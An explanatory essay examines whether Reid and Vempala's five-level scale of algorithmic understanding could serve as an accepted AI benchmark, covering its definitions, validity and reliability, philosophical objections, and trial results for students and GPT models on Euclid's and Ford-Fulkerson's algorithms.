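# Can a graded scale of algorithmic understanding become an accepted benchmark?

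## What a test of understanding has to prove

A scale of algorithmic understanding is a test that ranks people or AI models by how well they grasp a procedure, such as the method for finding the largest number that divides two others. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) proposed a scale with five levels: execution, step-by-step evaluation, representation, exemplification or explanation, and extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning. Reid and Vempala tested it on students and on three versions of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it). If the scale worked, a teacher could use it to place a student, and a company could use it to check a model before letting it tutor beginners or write code that people depend on.

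One example of a Level 1 question on the scale is GCD(24, 15), the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15. Suppose a student and a language model both give the correct answer, 3. The student may have used Euclid's method, which the test is about. She may instead have listed the divisors of both numbers and picked the largest one on both lists, which also works. Or she may believe, wrongly, that the greatest common divisor is the smallest prime that divides both numbers. That rule gives 3 here, but on GCD(462, 946), a harder question from the same test, it gives 2 instead of 22. The model could have done any of these things, or its training text could have contained this pair. The two correct answers therefore show that both can produce the right output for one easy input, but give little evidence of how either would do on another. In the 2024 trial, undergraduates, doctoral students and all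 three GPT versions averaged full marks on this question, so it did not distinguish between them.

### Two algorithms

An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous instructions that turns any permitted input into an output and then stops. Euclid's goes like this. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder. Then drop the larger number and do the same with the smaller number and the remainder. When a division leaves no remainder, the number you last divided by is the answer. For 24 and 15:

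- 24 = 1 × 15 + 9
- 15 = 1 × 9 + 6
- 9 = 1 × 6 + 3
- 6 = 2 × 3 + 0

The last divisor is 3. The method works because any number that divides both 24 and 15 also divides their difference, 9, and any number that divides both 15 and 9 also divides their sum, 24. The pair (15, 9) therefore has the same common divisors as the pair (24, 15), and the same holds at every later line. The remainders keep shrinking, so the process has to end. A student can carry out the divisions for years without noticing why they work.

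The other algorithm in the trial, Ford-Fulkerson, finds the greatest flow that can pass from a starting point to an end point through a network of one-way links, each with a maximum capacity. An example is traffic from an airport to an event venue. The algorithm repeatedly finds a path with spare capacity and sends as much flow along it as the link with the least spare capacity allows. It records that flow as capacity in the reverse direction so that a later path can undo it, and stops when no path with spare capacity remains.

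### Benchmarks and graded scales

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand for the phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the task and the metric, but the claim that they measure this kind of reasoning needs evidence.

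Most benchmarks report a percentage, which gives little information about what a test-taker can do. On a test with five questions, one for each level of the scale, a score of 60% could come from any of ten sets of three right answers, even the three hardest. "Level 3" is much more specific, because it implies that the test-taker can do what Levels 1, 2 and 3 require and cannot do what Levels 4 and 5 require. Of the 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, only six fit a strict scale of this kind: none right, only the first right, only the first two right, and so on up to all five. Real data need not fit perfectly, since people slip and guess. But if misfits are common, the level gives no more information than a percentage.

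Each level of a graded scale should also describe what the test-taker understands. *Scoring Rubric Development* (Moskal and Leydens, 2000) gives an example of a rubric, a set of written rules for scoring answers. One girl says that 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49 are all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5, and her classmate says there are more. To reach the top level, a student has to agree with the classmate and explain clearly that more numbers lie in between. A student at the middle level also agrees with the classmate but thinks there are finitely many numbers, and a student at the bottom level thinks the list is complete. A teacher who learns that a student is at the middle level knows which belief to correct, which she couldn't know from a score of 50%.

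### Constructs, validity and reliability

The construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. In an algorithms exam, it might be understanding of Euclid's algorithm. The grader sees only four written divisions and perhaps a paragraph of explanation, and has to infer the student's understanding from them.

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports inferring the construct from the score. Suppose students must write Euclid's algorithm by hand as a Python function, and the grader takes off marks for every missing colon. A student who understands the algorithm might then get a low mark because the exam also measures knowledge of Python syntax. The exam can also measure too little, as it would if every question required a computation and none required explaining why the method works.

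*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability as the extent to which scores stay the same across occasions, editions of the test and raters. A student's score can depend on the edition she gets, even if her understanding is the same. Reid and Vempala gave each student one of three versions at random, and the harder GCD question used a different pair of numbers in each. Euclid's method needs two divisions for 462 and 946, three for 1008 and 468, and four for 4088 and 1241. A student who gets one division in ten wrong would answer correctly about 81% of the time with the first pair and about 66% of the time with the last.

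Inter-rater agreement, the part of reliability that concerns graders, is the extent to which independent graders give the same answer the same score. Any two graders will agree about whether 24 divided by 15 leaves 9, but explanations are harder to grade consistently. Reid and Vempala's marking scheme gives an explanation two thirds of a point each for being correct, suiting its audience and conveying intuition. If a student explains Euclid's algorithm by cutting a rectangle into squares, one grader might find this illuminating and give 2, while another finds it confusing and gives 1.33. Researchers usually summarize such differences with a coefficient, which in its common forms corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Moskal and Leydens note that a single grader can also become inconsistent, through tiredness or through knowing whose paper it is. For example, they may grade a correct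 answer from a failing student more harshly than the same answer from a strong one. Presumably the same can happen when a grader knows that a machine wrote the answer.

A test can be reliable in all these ways and still be invalid. Suppose a lecturer grades the explanations by counting words. Any two graders will get the same number, today or next month, and if students write at a steady length, the scores will hardly change between editions. The scores are very reliable, but they measure how much students write, not how well they understand. A test can't be valid without being reliable, though, because scores that vary for no reason can't be good evidence of anything. This is why Moskal and Leydens call reliability a prerequisite for validity.

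*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports a result close to the word-count case. The researchers gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers were moderately consistent, holding up fairly well when the researchers rephrased the items and less well when they reversed the order of the answer options. The questionnaires also correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. But the scores did not match the models' behavior, such as the reference letters they wrote for men and women and the neighborhoods they recommended to Black and white users. For sexism and racism, some of the correlations between scores and behavior were negative. Neither the consistency of the answers nor the correlations between questionnaires would have revealed this problem. An algorithms exam is probably less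 exposed to it than an attitude questionnaire, because a model can reject a sexist statement and still behave in sexist ways, whereas it can't answer a GCD question correctly without producing the right number.

### Five sources of evidence

Psychologists and educators have worked on these problems for far longer than AI researchers have. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that psychological tests and AI benchmarks have much the same structure, but the validity theory behind the tests is much more mature. The main American reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the country's professional associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). In its 2014 edition, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores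 for a particular use, so it makes no sense to call a test valid without specifying both, and each use needs its own support. For example, reaching Level 4 on Euclid's algorithm might be decent grounds for letting a model explain the algorithm to beginners, but poor grounds for letting it modify a traffic-routing program unsupervised.

That support comes from five sources, which *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, sums up in a short question each. For a scale of algorithm understanding they become:

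| Source of evidence | Question for the scale |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions at each level cover what understanding an algorithm involves? |
| Response processes | Do test-takers reach their answers by the kind of thinking the level describes? |
| Internal structure | Do those who succeed at a higher level nearly always succeed at the lower ones? |
| Relations to other variables | Do higher levels go with better performance on related tasks outside the test? |
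| Consequences | What happens when people act on the scores, and does it expose a flaw in what the scores mean? |

A small test is weakest in the content it covers. Euclid's algorithm concerns arithmetic and Ford-Fulkerson concerns networks, and both have little to do with sorting a list or searching a text. Moskal and Leydens remark of a similar case that fifty correct additions do not show that a student can divide. Good results on these two algorithms would support a claim about them, but a claim about algorithms in general would require testing many more.

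For relations to other variables, the scale can be compared with an independent benchmark meant to measure the same ability. If both measure it, their scores should correlate strongly. After Jung and colleagues' result, it would be unwise to rely on that comparison alone. A better check would be whether test-takers at Level 5 beat those at Level 3 on a practical task, such as finding the bug in an unfamiliar implementation of Euclid's algorithm.

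A bad outcome does not automatically count against a test. Suppose schools replace human tutors with a model that reached Level 4, and parents object. Their objection may be a good one, but it does not change what the score means. If the pupils learn less because the model's explanations only looked clear to the graders, however, then the score did not mean what people thought it did.

### Whether the inner process matters

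Much of the dispute over machine understanding concerns the second row of the table. Reid and Vempala define understanding functionally, by what it enables a test-taker to do, whatever happens inside. Following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, they take understanding something to mean being able to manipulate an internal representation of it and draw useful inferences. Wilkenfeld leaves open what such a representation looks like, so only the answers are tested in practice. The test-taker need not use Euclid's method. At Level 1, it only has to give the right outputs for simple inputs.

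On the opposing view, how an answer comes about is part of what understanding is. Picture a program that does nothing but look up the answer in a stored list of greatest common divisors for every pair of numbers up to 1,000. It gets GCD(24, 15) right, and by the letter of the definition it has Level 1 understanding. To many people that sounds absurd. Reid and Vempala accept consequences of this sort: they say themselves that a hard-coded script could achieve the first three levels, and they classify those levels as shallow learning. A functionalist would add that the list gives itself away as soon as the questions change. It has no entry for 4088 and 1241. Nor does it hold an answer to another of their questions, which number below 55 makes Euclid's method take the most steps when paired with 55. (It is 34, the Fibonacci number just before 55.)

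Reid and Vempala also answer the objection that GPT might be exploiting statistical correlations in its training text. First, they filled the computation questions with random numbers, so the exact questions were almost certainly new to the model. Second, they argue that one can judge how useful a representation is without knowing how it arose. The first reply works well for computations but is much weaker for a question like why consecutive Fibonacci numbers are the worst case for Euclid's algorithm. A model may simply have read the standard answer, although, as they fairly point out, a student may have read it too.

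The two camps may be closer in practice than they sound. A functionalist would need nothing more than a test that included every relevant question. Real tests include only some of them, and the user wants to know how the test-taker would do on the rest. A test-taker that follows a general method will probably cope, while one that relies on a shortcut will fail wherever the shortcut doesn't work. So even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to want evidence about the process. Moskal and Leydens advise asking for an explanation along with the answer in any test of reasoning. This helps with students, but it helps less than one would hope with a language model, because the explanation is more text that the model could have learned to produce.

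### What "accepted" could mean

A benchmark can win acceptance in at least three senses: other researchers may use it, developers may report its scores when they release a model, or official bodies may rely on it when they assess models. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, has relied on tests that others built, analyzing how 22 leading models scored on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

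Official bodies can also help make a test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI and an AI center within NIST released DualChem in October 2026, with 600 chemistry questions for judging how much a model could help someone with knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the questions had to be ones no model had seen. Keeping questions secret makes acceptance in the first sense harder, because researchers adopt a test more readily when they can read and rerun it. Reid and Vempala printed their survey questions in their paper, where they can end up in a model's training data.

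Acceptance also encourages further acceptance. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to record what each candidate benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is, judging by the benchmark's construction, validation and use by others. It also lists, as a practical consideration, whether others have already reported results on the same benchmark. This is sensible because earlier results give a new score some context, but it also gives a popular test an advantage over a better one that nobody has used yet.

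## The five-level scale and its definitions

Reid and Vempala wanted a definition of understanding that applies to both students and language models, and that an algorithm could test. They therefore assume little about the test-taker, which has a long-term memory and computes with a limited working memory. It knows an algorithm if its long-term memory contains some representation of it, and it understands the algorithm to the extent that it can use that representation to answer questions. It works out an output by running some internal algorithm, which need not be the one under test, as with the student who lists divisors.

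In these definitions, the execution path is the sequence of states that an algorithm goes through on a given input, and the trace adds the contents of its memory at every step. A property is anything about a path or trace that is either true or false, such as whether it contains at least five divisions.

### Where the idea comes from

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) introduced the idea that understanding a thing means having a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. Wilkenfeld reasons that understanding something has to do with being able to manipulate it, and that because understanding is mental, the manipulations it requires must be mental too. Søndergaard's *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) explains that such manipulation includes correcting mistakes in the representation as well as solving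 problems with it, and that it should normally help one deal with the thing itself. If Søndergaard understands his wife, for example, he can predict what will upset her after a long day and avoid doing it. Someone who understands Euclid's algorithm can likewise predict, without running it, that 700 and 7 will take a single division, and can probably repair a program that gets this wrong.

What counts as useful depends on the purpose. Søndergaard repeats Wilkenfeld's example of someone who scored 4 on the AP calculus exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. An employer looking for a summer intern might say that she understands calculus. An elite mathematics department hiring a professor would say that she doesn't, and if she applied there as a student, the answer would be unclear. Her knowledge is the same in all three cases. Reid and Vempala's definitions don't specify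 a purpose, so whoever uses the scale has to supply one.

### Levels 1 to 3

A test-taker understands an algorithm at Level 1, execution, if it gets the easy cases right, such as GCD(24, 15). Formally, there must be limits M₀ and T₀ such that the test-taker gives the right output for every input on which the algorithm needs at most M₀ memory and T₀ time.

At Level 2, step-by-step evaluation, the test-taker can also produce the execution path, in words, in code or as an unambiguous diagram. The input must be one that the algorithm can handle within the test-taker's own working memory. The example is GCD(462, 948):

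- 948 = 2 × 462 + 24
- 462 = 19 × 24 + 6
- 24 = 4 × 6 + 0

The answer is 6. A student who only knows how to list divisors fails at this level, even with the right answer, because the student must follow the steps of the algorithm being tested.

Level 3, representation, requires Levels 1 and 2 plus a set of instructions that works for any permitted input. The instructions can be code, a structured description, a diagram of a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) or an unambiguous description in ordinary language. For Euclid's algorithm, the task is to write a function that finds the greatest common divisor of any two integers. In Python, for positive integers, this is enough:

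```
def gcd(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when a is divided by b, so each pass through the loop is one division.

Reid and Vempala place two levels of deep learning above these three levels of shallow learning, using both terms as education researchers do. They match the levels to a list of cognitive processes by the psychologist Richard Mayer, who built on Benjamin Bloom's 1956 taxonomy of educational goals. Levels 1 to 3 correspond to recognizing, recalling and executing, and Levels 4 and 5 to the categories "understanding" and "analyzing". The match is imperfect because the five-level scale puts executing before understanding, whereas the 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy, to which Mayer contributed, puts executing a procedure under "apply", the category after "understand".

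### Levels 4 and 5

The top two levels each have a mathematical branch, marked a, and a language branch, marked b. Reid and Vempala separated the branches because they expected models to show a bigger gap than students between reasoning with mathematics and in words.

At Level 4a, exemplification, the test-taker receives a property of the execution path and has to produce an input that has it or report that none exists. The example is to find the number x below 55 for which GCD(55, x) takes the most steps. The answer is 34, which can be found by working backwards. The smallest pair of different numbers that needs one division is 2 and 1. In any division, the larger number is at least the sum of the smaller number and the remainder, so the smallest pair that needs two divisions is 3 and 2. The pairs continue along the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it,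 up to 34 and 21 for seven divisions and 55 and 34 for eight. No x below 55 can therefore need nine, and only 34 needs eight, because a smaller x is below the minimum and a larger one leaves a remainder under 21, too small for the seven divisions that would have to follow.

Level 4b is explanation. The test-taker is given an audience and either the algorithm or a property of one of its execution paths, and has to write a text that describes the steps accurately, shortens the description by referring to algorithms the audience already knows, and conveys intuition through examples and analogies. In the example, the audience is a student who can do basic arithmetic but struggles with algebra and with division with remainders. A good explanation might avoid division by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, at which point that number is the answer.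 Starting with 24 and 15, this gives 15 and 9, then 9 and 6, then 6 and 3, then 3 and 3, so the answer is 3.

Level 5a, extrapolation, covers two kinds of task. In one, the test-taker sees a different algorithm and has to determine whether it always gives the same output as the original, and if not, find an input on which they differ. In the other, the test-taker receives a relation between inputs, such as "the first number is doubled", and has to find two related inputs with different execution paths. The example is a claim to prove or refute: if x is greater than y, then GCD(2x, y) requires more divisions than GCD(x, y). The claim is true for 4 and 3, where doubling the 4 raises the count from two to three, but false for 3 and 2. GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions (3 = 1 × 2 + 1 and 2 = 2 × 1 + 0), while GCD(6, 2) takes one (6 = 3 × 2 + 0).

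Level 5b, counterfactual reasoning, is the same task done in words. The test-taker explains to an audience how two algorithms differ, or describes a property that shows how the execution paths of related inputs differ. The example task is to explain why consecutive Fibonacci numbers make Euclid's algorithm take the most iterations. According to Reid and Vempala, a correct answer would point out that dividing one Fibonacci number by the previous one leaves a remainder equal to the one before that. The numbers therefore shrink by a factor of only about 1.618 per step, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input. This is true, but it doesn't show that no other pair takes longer. Proving that requires something like the backwards argument above, and the definition doesn't specify whether a full answer has to include it.

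### Definitions that are too easy to satisfy

Level 1 requires only that some limits exist, so one can choose them to suit the test-taker. If T₀ is so low that no input qualifies, even a program that never answers meets the condition. If T₀ allows exactly one division, a program that always returns the smaller of the two numbers passes, because one division is enough only when the smaller number divides the larger. If M₀ leaves room only for one-digit numbers, a program can pass by looking up answers in a table with 45 entries.

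The limits also measure difficulty by the wrong algorithm for some test-takers. By the definition, 55 and 34 are a hard pair because Euclid's method needs eight divisions, but a student who lists divisors quickly sees that 5 × 11 and 2 × 17 share no prime factors. The pair 20,806 and 10,403 is easy by Euclid's method, which needs one division, but the student has to search for a long time because the smallest divisor of 10,403 above 1 is 101.

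Level 2 has a different problem with limits, because it depends on the test-taker's own working memory and so demands more of those with a larger one. A child who can manage two-digit numbers in her head and a model that can manage fifty-digit numbers could both be at Level 2, and they would have the same label despite that difference. It is also unclear whether paper counts as working memory. In the survey, the Level 1 question about 24 and 15 already includes the instruction to show each step, so it differs from the Level 2 question mainly in the size of the numbers.

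Reid and Vempala concede that a hard-coded script could reach Level 3. The script would be short, needing only the function above, a line that prints each division, and a command that prints the function's own code. But the problem extends to higher levels than they acknowledge. A script could try every x from 1 to 54, count the divisions for each and print 34. Another could test the doubling claim on one pair after another, and would refute it at the first, 2 and 1, where both calculations take one division. Someone would have to turn the question into code first, and most of the understanding may lie in that step. Still, once a programmer has stated the property as code, a search will find an example if one exists, though in general it can't establish that none does.

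### Definitions that nobody can satisfy

No one can meet Level 5a if it is read literally. Suppose a test-taker could always determine whether another algorithm agrees with Euclid's. Take any program P, and modify Euclid's algorithm so that, before it returns an answer for a pair (a, b), it runs P for a + b steps. If P has stopped by then, the modified version returns 0, which is never the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers. Otherwise it returns the usual answer. This version always finishes, and it agrees with Euclid's algorithm on every pair exactly when P never stops. The test-taker could therefore determine, for any program, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The same argument shows that no one can fully meet the part of Level 4a that requires the test-taker to report that no input has a given property.

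Reid and Vempala presumably meant only that the test-taker can answer typical questions of this form. The result then depends on which questions count as typical. For example, a version of Euclid's algorithm that stops after at most five divisions and returns the last divisor agrees with the original on every pair of numbers up to 20, because the smallest pair that needs six divisions is 21 and 13. For that pair it returns 2 instead of 1. A test-taker that tried a hundred pairs of small numbers would conclude that the two versions are equivalent, and a test made up of variants that fail on small numbers would never reveal that the test-taker checks only small numbers.

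Some of the survey questions also fit the definitions poorly. Doubling the 4 in the pair 4 and 3 gives two related inputs with different execution paths, which is all Level 5a requires, but it doesn't refute the claim in the example. Another question is whether sa + tb = GCD(a, b) has exactly one solution in integers s and t. It has more than one (for 24 and 15, both 2 × 24 − 3 × 15 and 5 × 15 − 3 × 24 equal 3), but this is a fact about divisors and has little to do with how Euclid's algorithm runs. The Fibonacci question at Level 5b would fit just as well under Level 4b, which covers explaining a property of an execution path.

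Ford-Fulkerson does not specify how to find the next path with spare capacity, so two correct implementations can go through different states on the same network. One Level 4a question is to give a network on which the algorithm sends exactly six flows before it stops. Reid and Vempala made this question ambiguous on purpose to discourage trial and error. Their intended answer is a network with six separate routes from start to end, which works with any search method. A test on other algorithms of this kind would need equally careful questions or a specified search method.

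### Whether the levels form a ladder

Reid and Vempala intend each level to be harder than the one before, but they acknowledge that the levels "do not formally follow each other". Only Level 3 includes the lower levels in its definition. A lecturer who explains Euclid's algorithm well but makes a mistake in every long division could be at Level 4b without being at Level 2. A model that writes correct code after getting the calculation wrong, as GPT models sometimes did in the trial, is not at Level 3 by the definition. Determining whether such cases are rare requires data.

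The two branches add to the problem. If one student reaches 5a and 3 but not 4b, and another reaches 4b but not 4a, neither is clearly ahead. The philosophy behind the scale gives little reason to expect a single order. In a later paper, *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) argues that understanding has at least two separate dimensions: how accurately one represents the world and what the representation enables one to do. One student may know exactly why Euclid's algorithm works but be slow to apply it, while another may apply it to many problems but slightly misunderstand why it works.

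The language levels also depend on the audience. The explanation by repeated subtraction suits a student who struggles with remainders but would bore one who knows modular arithmetic. For the second student, another version of the survey requires an explanation of the proof. Repeated subtraction also changes the algorithm, since it takes more steps than division, so an explanation that suits its audience can be less accurate. The definition doesn't require the audience to learn anything, although whether they do would be a natural test of an explanation.

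### Does it matter how the answers are produced?

Reid and Vempala give a practical reason for judging by answers alone. Scientists don't know precisely how human memory works, so a definition that depended on the mechanism would be hard to apply even to students. They also think the case for machine understanding is stronger for algorithms than for language. Critics of language models, such as the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argue that a system trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning, which depends on what speakers intend and on things in the world. But a program states an algorithm completely, so Reid and Vempala suggest that one might argue a computer can observe all of it.

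This helps against the charge that a model lacks the necessary information, but it does not answer the objection that the model might use the information in the wrong way. The philosopher Ned Block made the most radical version of that objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Imagine that programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. A machine then answers each remark by finding a listed conversation that begins the same way and printing its next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence is that of the programmers. If the programmers knew their algorithms, the machine would also reach Level 5 on Euclid, so even a perfect score on every possible question would not be enough to show understanding.

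An obvious objection is that no such machine could exist, since Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he needs only logical possibility, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But a test designer can reasonably care about what is feasible. Large enough random numbers rule out a list, since there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits, far too many to store. This protection disappears when the questions are few and public, so a list of thirty answers would get full marks on every version of the survey.

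Others worry that Block's view is chauvinist, since it might deny intelligence to anyone whose mind works differently from ours. Block rejects this, saying he would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information quite differently. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a list of prepared answers, are not good enough. He can't say what the good kinds have in common, beyond a certain "richness" that perhaps involves general principles of learning and problem solving. This limits what his argument can establish about a language model, which doesn't simply search a list, though parts of its answers may come from memory.

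Reid and Vempala's limit on working memory does not exclude a list of answers, because the list sits in long-term memory, for which they set no limit. Adding one would exclude the largest lists, but the definition would then depend on how the test-taker works inside. Block makes the same point about behavioral definitions of intelligence. He argues that people who add a requirement that the machine avoid an explosive search have accepted his view that the process matters.

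Wilkenfeld has since proposed a theory, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), on which the way a person stores information does matter. On this theory, a person understands something better if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician could have rebuilt the proof from a few principles. By this standard, the four-line function above is far better than a table of all pairs up to 1,000, which needs about half a million entries and covers less. However, Wilkenfeld is writing about people, and he thinks a computer could compress a proof by exploiting patterns in its symbols without understanding it. Even if the theory applied to models, a model's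 answers alone would not show how compactly it stores an algorithm.

Block's argument seems convincing against the claim that understanding is only giving the right answers. It is less damaging if Reid and Vempala's definitions are working definitions for a test. Block says he would give some weight to a behavioral definition of intelligence if anyone had offered a reason to think it would help empirical theories, but he saw none. The same standard suits the scale. If the levels predict performance outside the test, they are useful whatever they are called. Otherwise, there is little reason left to use the functional definition.

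### What a standard test would have to fix

Someone would have to specify the open parts of the definitions for two laboratories to have a chance of getting the same result for the same model. The table gives one possible choice for each part.

| Level | What is open | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The limits M₀ and T₀ | Random pairs below 1,000 that need at most five divisions |
| 2 | The size of the inputs, and the aids allowed | The same range of larger numbers for everyone, with paper but no calculator or code |
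| 3 | What counts as unambiguous | Code must run correctly on hidden inputs; a second person must be able to follow a description literally |
| 4a | Which properties to use | A list with proved answers, including properties that no input has |
| 4b | The audience | A written profile of the reader, with sample answers for each score |
| 5a | Which other algorithms to use | Variants with proved answers, some equivalent and some that fail only on large inputs |
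| 5b | The audience, and how much proof to expect | The same profiles, with a statement of what a full answer must prove |

The rule about aids matters more for models now than it did in 2024, because a model that can run code could solve many of the mathematical questions by search. For a person, Wilkenfeld would count knowing how to use a computational aid as part of understanding, but not merely knowing which button starts the program.

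The definitions also treat success as all or nothing. Reid and Vempala say that one could add a failure probability that depends on the test-taker's internal randomness and on the memory and time required, but they don't propose a value. If the standard for a level is 95% correct, a test-taker that is right only 80% of the time would still get ten questions out of ten about 11% of the time, and twenty out of twenty about 1%. To be 95% confident that a test-taker meets the standard, one needs 59 correct answers in a row, or 93 questions with at most one mistake. A model can answer that many in minutes. Students in the survey answer one question per level, and at five minutes per question, answering 59 would take a student almost five hours for one level of one algorithm.

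Individual answers also need a pass mark. Under Reid and Vempala's marking scheme, an explanation that is correct and suits its audience but conveys no intuition gets 1.33 out of 2. It still fails Level 4b, whose definition includes conveying intuition. A school choosing a tutor might reject such an explanation, while a company that wants accurate technical documentation might accept it. As in the calculus example, this suggests setting different pass marks for different uses and publishing the individual scores alongside the level.

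Finally, the scale needs a rule for turning the results into a level. If the level is the highest one passed, the lecturer who can't divide is at Level 4. If she also has to pass every lower level, she is at Level 1 at best, below a student who can follow the steps without knowing why they work. Separate results for the mathematical and language branches would describe her better, but users would have to read a profile instead of a single number.

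## The first trial on students and GPT models

Reid and Vempala tried the scale on students first, because a student's level of education gives a rough idea of what scores to expect. They recruited 34 students from algorithms courses at one university, 24 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Each student rated their own understanding of either Euclid's algorithm or Ford-Fulkerson and then answered five questions about it, one for each level. The survey for each algorithm had three versions. Questions 4 and 5 came from either the mathematical or the language branch, so no student answered questions from both branches at the same level.

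GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then each took 30 surveys per algorithm, with random numbers and slightly varied networks. Each survey ran in a new chat, where the model could see its earlier answers in that survey. The instructions were to answer concisely and explain only when a question requested it. Reid and Vempala threw out three of the network surveys because the answers weren't comparable with the rest, which left 27. They graded everything by hand, scoring answers 0 (incorrect), 1 (partly correct or superficial) or 2 (correct and thorough) and using the separate three-part scheme for explanations.

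The three models date from January, April and May 2024, and the paper first appeared that June. The results therefore reflect what models could do in early 2024.

### Three predictions

Reid and Vempala predicted that scores would never rise from one level to the next, and that doctoral students would do better than undergraduates. The average score across all students fell at every step from question 1 to question 5. Doctoral students scored higher overall, and the difference was statistically significant (if the groups were equal, a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time). Their advantage came from questions 4 and 5. The groups did not differ significantly on the first three questions, as one would expect if those questions test shallow learning that both groups have finished.

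They also predicted that newer GPT models would do better at the higher levels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 on every question and did not differ significantly from each other. GPT-4's average came close to that of the doctoral students, who were significantly better only on question 5. On average, the models beat the undergraduates on questions 3, 4 and 5.

The last prediction, that the gap between mathematics and language would be larger for models, held only in part. On Ford-Fulkerson, all three models did significantly better with language. On Euclid's algorithm, they did so only at Level 4; at Level 5, their language scores were the same or slightly lower. Reid and Vempala also correctly expected the models to be good at code. The models did better on question 3 than on question 2, while the students did better on question 2.

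### The averages by level

The averages for Ford-Fulkerson show how much the pooled results hide. The maximum is 2.

| Level | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Undergraduates | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, step-by-step evaluation | 1.27 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 3, representation | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 4a, exemplification | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4b, explanation | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
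| 5a, extrapolation | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| 5b, counterfactual reasoning | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

GPT-3.5 averaged 0.80 at Level 3, 0.17 at 4a, 0.76 at 4b, 0.07 at 5a and 0.77 at 5b. The Level 3 score is odd because Reid and Vempala describe all the models as nearly perfect at code.

The doctoral students did better at Level 4a than at Level 3, although higher levels are meant to be harder. GPT-4 also did better at a higher level on Euclid's algorithm, scoring 1.57 at Level 2 and 2.00 at Level 3. The most striking case is GPT-4 on the language branch of Ford-Fulkerson, where its averages rose from Level 2 to Level 5b (1.27, 1.57, 1.76 and 1.77) instead of falling.

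The comparison with doctoral students also depends on the branch of Level 4. GPT-4 was good at explaining the algorithm and bad at constructing examples, while the doctoral students were the opposite. A school choosing between them would therefore pick GPT-4 to explain the method and the doctoral students to write practice problems. Averaging the two branches hides this difference. GPT-4 then gets 1.20 and the doctoral students get 1.14, which seems to support the statement that they perform at a comparable level.

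Something similar happened with the third prediction. Reid and Vempala report that students did about equally well on both branches of Ford-Fulkerson, or slightly worse on language, but the students look balanced only because the groups' results lean in different directions. The undergraduates were 1.33 points better at 5b than at 5a, almost the same gap as GPT-4o's 1.36. The doctoral students had almost no gap at Level 5 and a large one in favor of mathematics at Level 4.

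These numbers come from very few people and are easy to overinterpret. Suppose five doctoral students tried the Level 4a question. Four perfect answers and one blank would give the published average of 1.60. If one more student had left it blank, the average would have been 1.20, the same as at Level 3, and the reversal would be gone. The published averages therefore can't refute the order of the levels, but they support it much less than the smooth decline in the pooled scores suggests.

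Even a smooth decline would not show that the levels form a ladder. Suppose six out of ten students pass Level 3 and five pass Level 4. The average falls as predicted, but as many as four of the ten could have passed Level 4 without passing Level 3. Finding out requires looking at individual answer patterns, as formal tests of level order do.

### What the answers looked like

Nine students received the Level 4a question about a network that takes exactly six flows. Six described the intended network of separate routes, and the other three didn't try. Reid and Vempala doubt that the six ran the algorithm in their heads. The students probably knew about parallel routes and saw that these would work. None of the models' networks needed six flows. Those that Reid and Vempala examined were all too small, allowing at most five flows whichever paths were chosen. They take this as a sign that GPT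 can't manipulate its representation of networks to find useful shortcuts.

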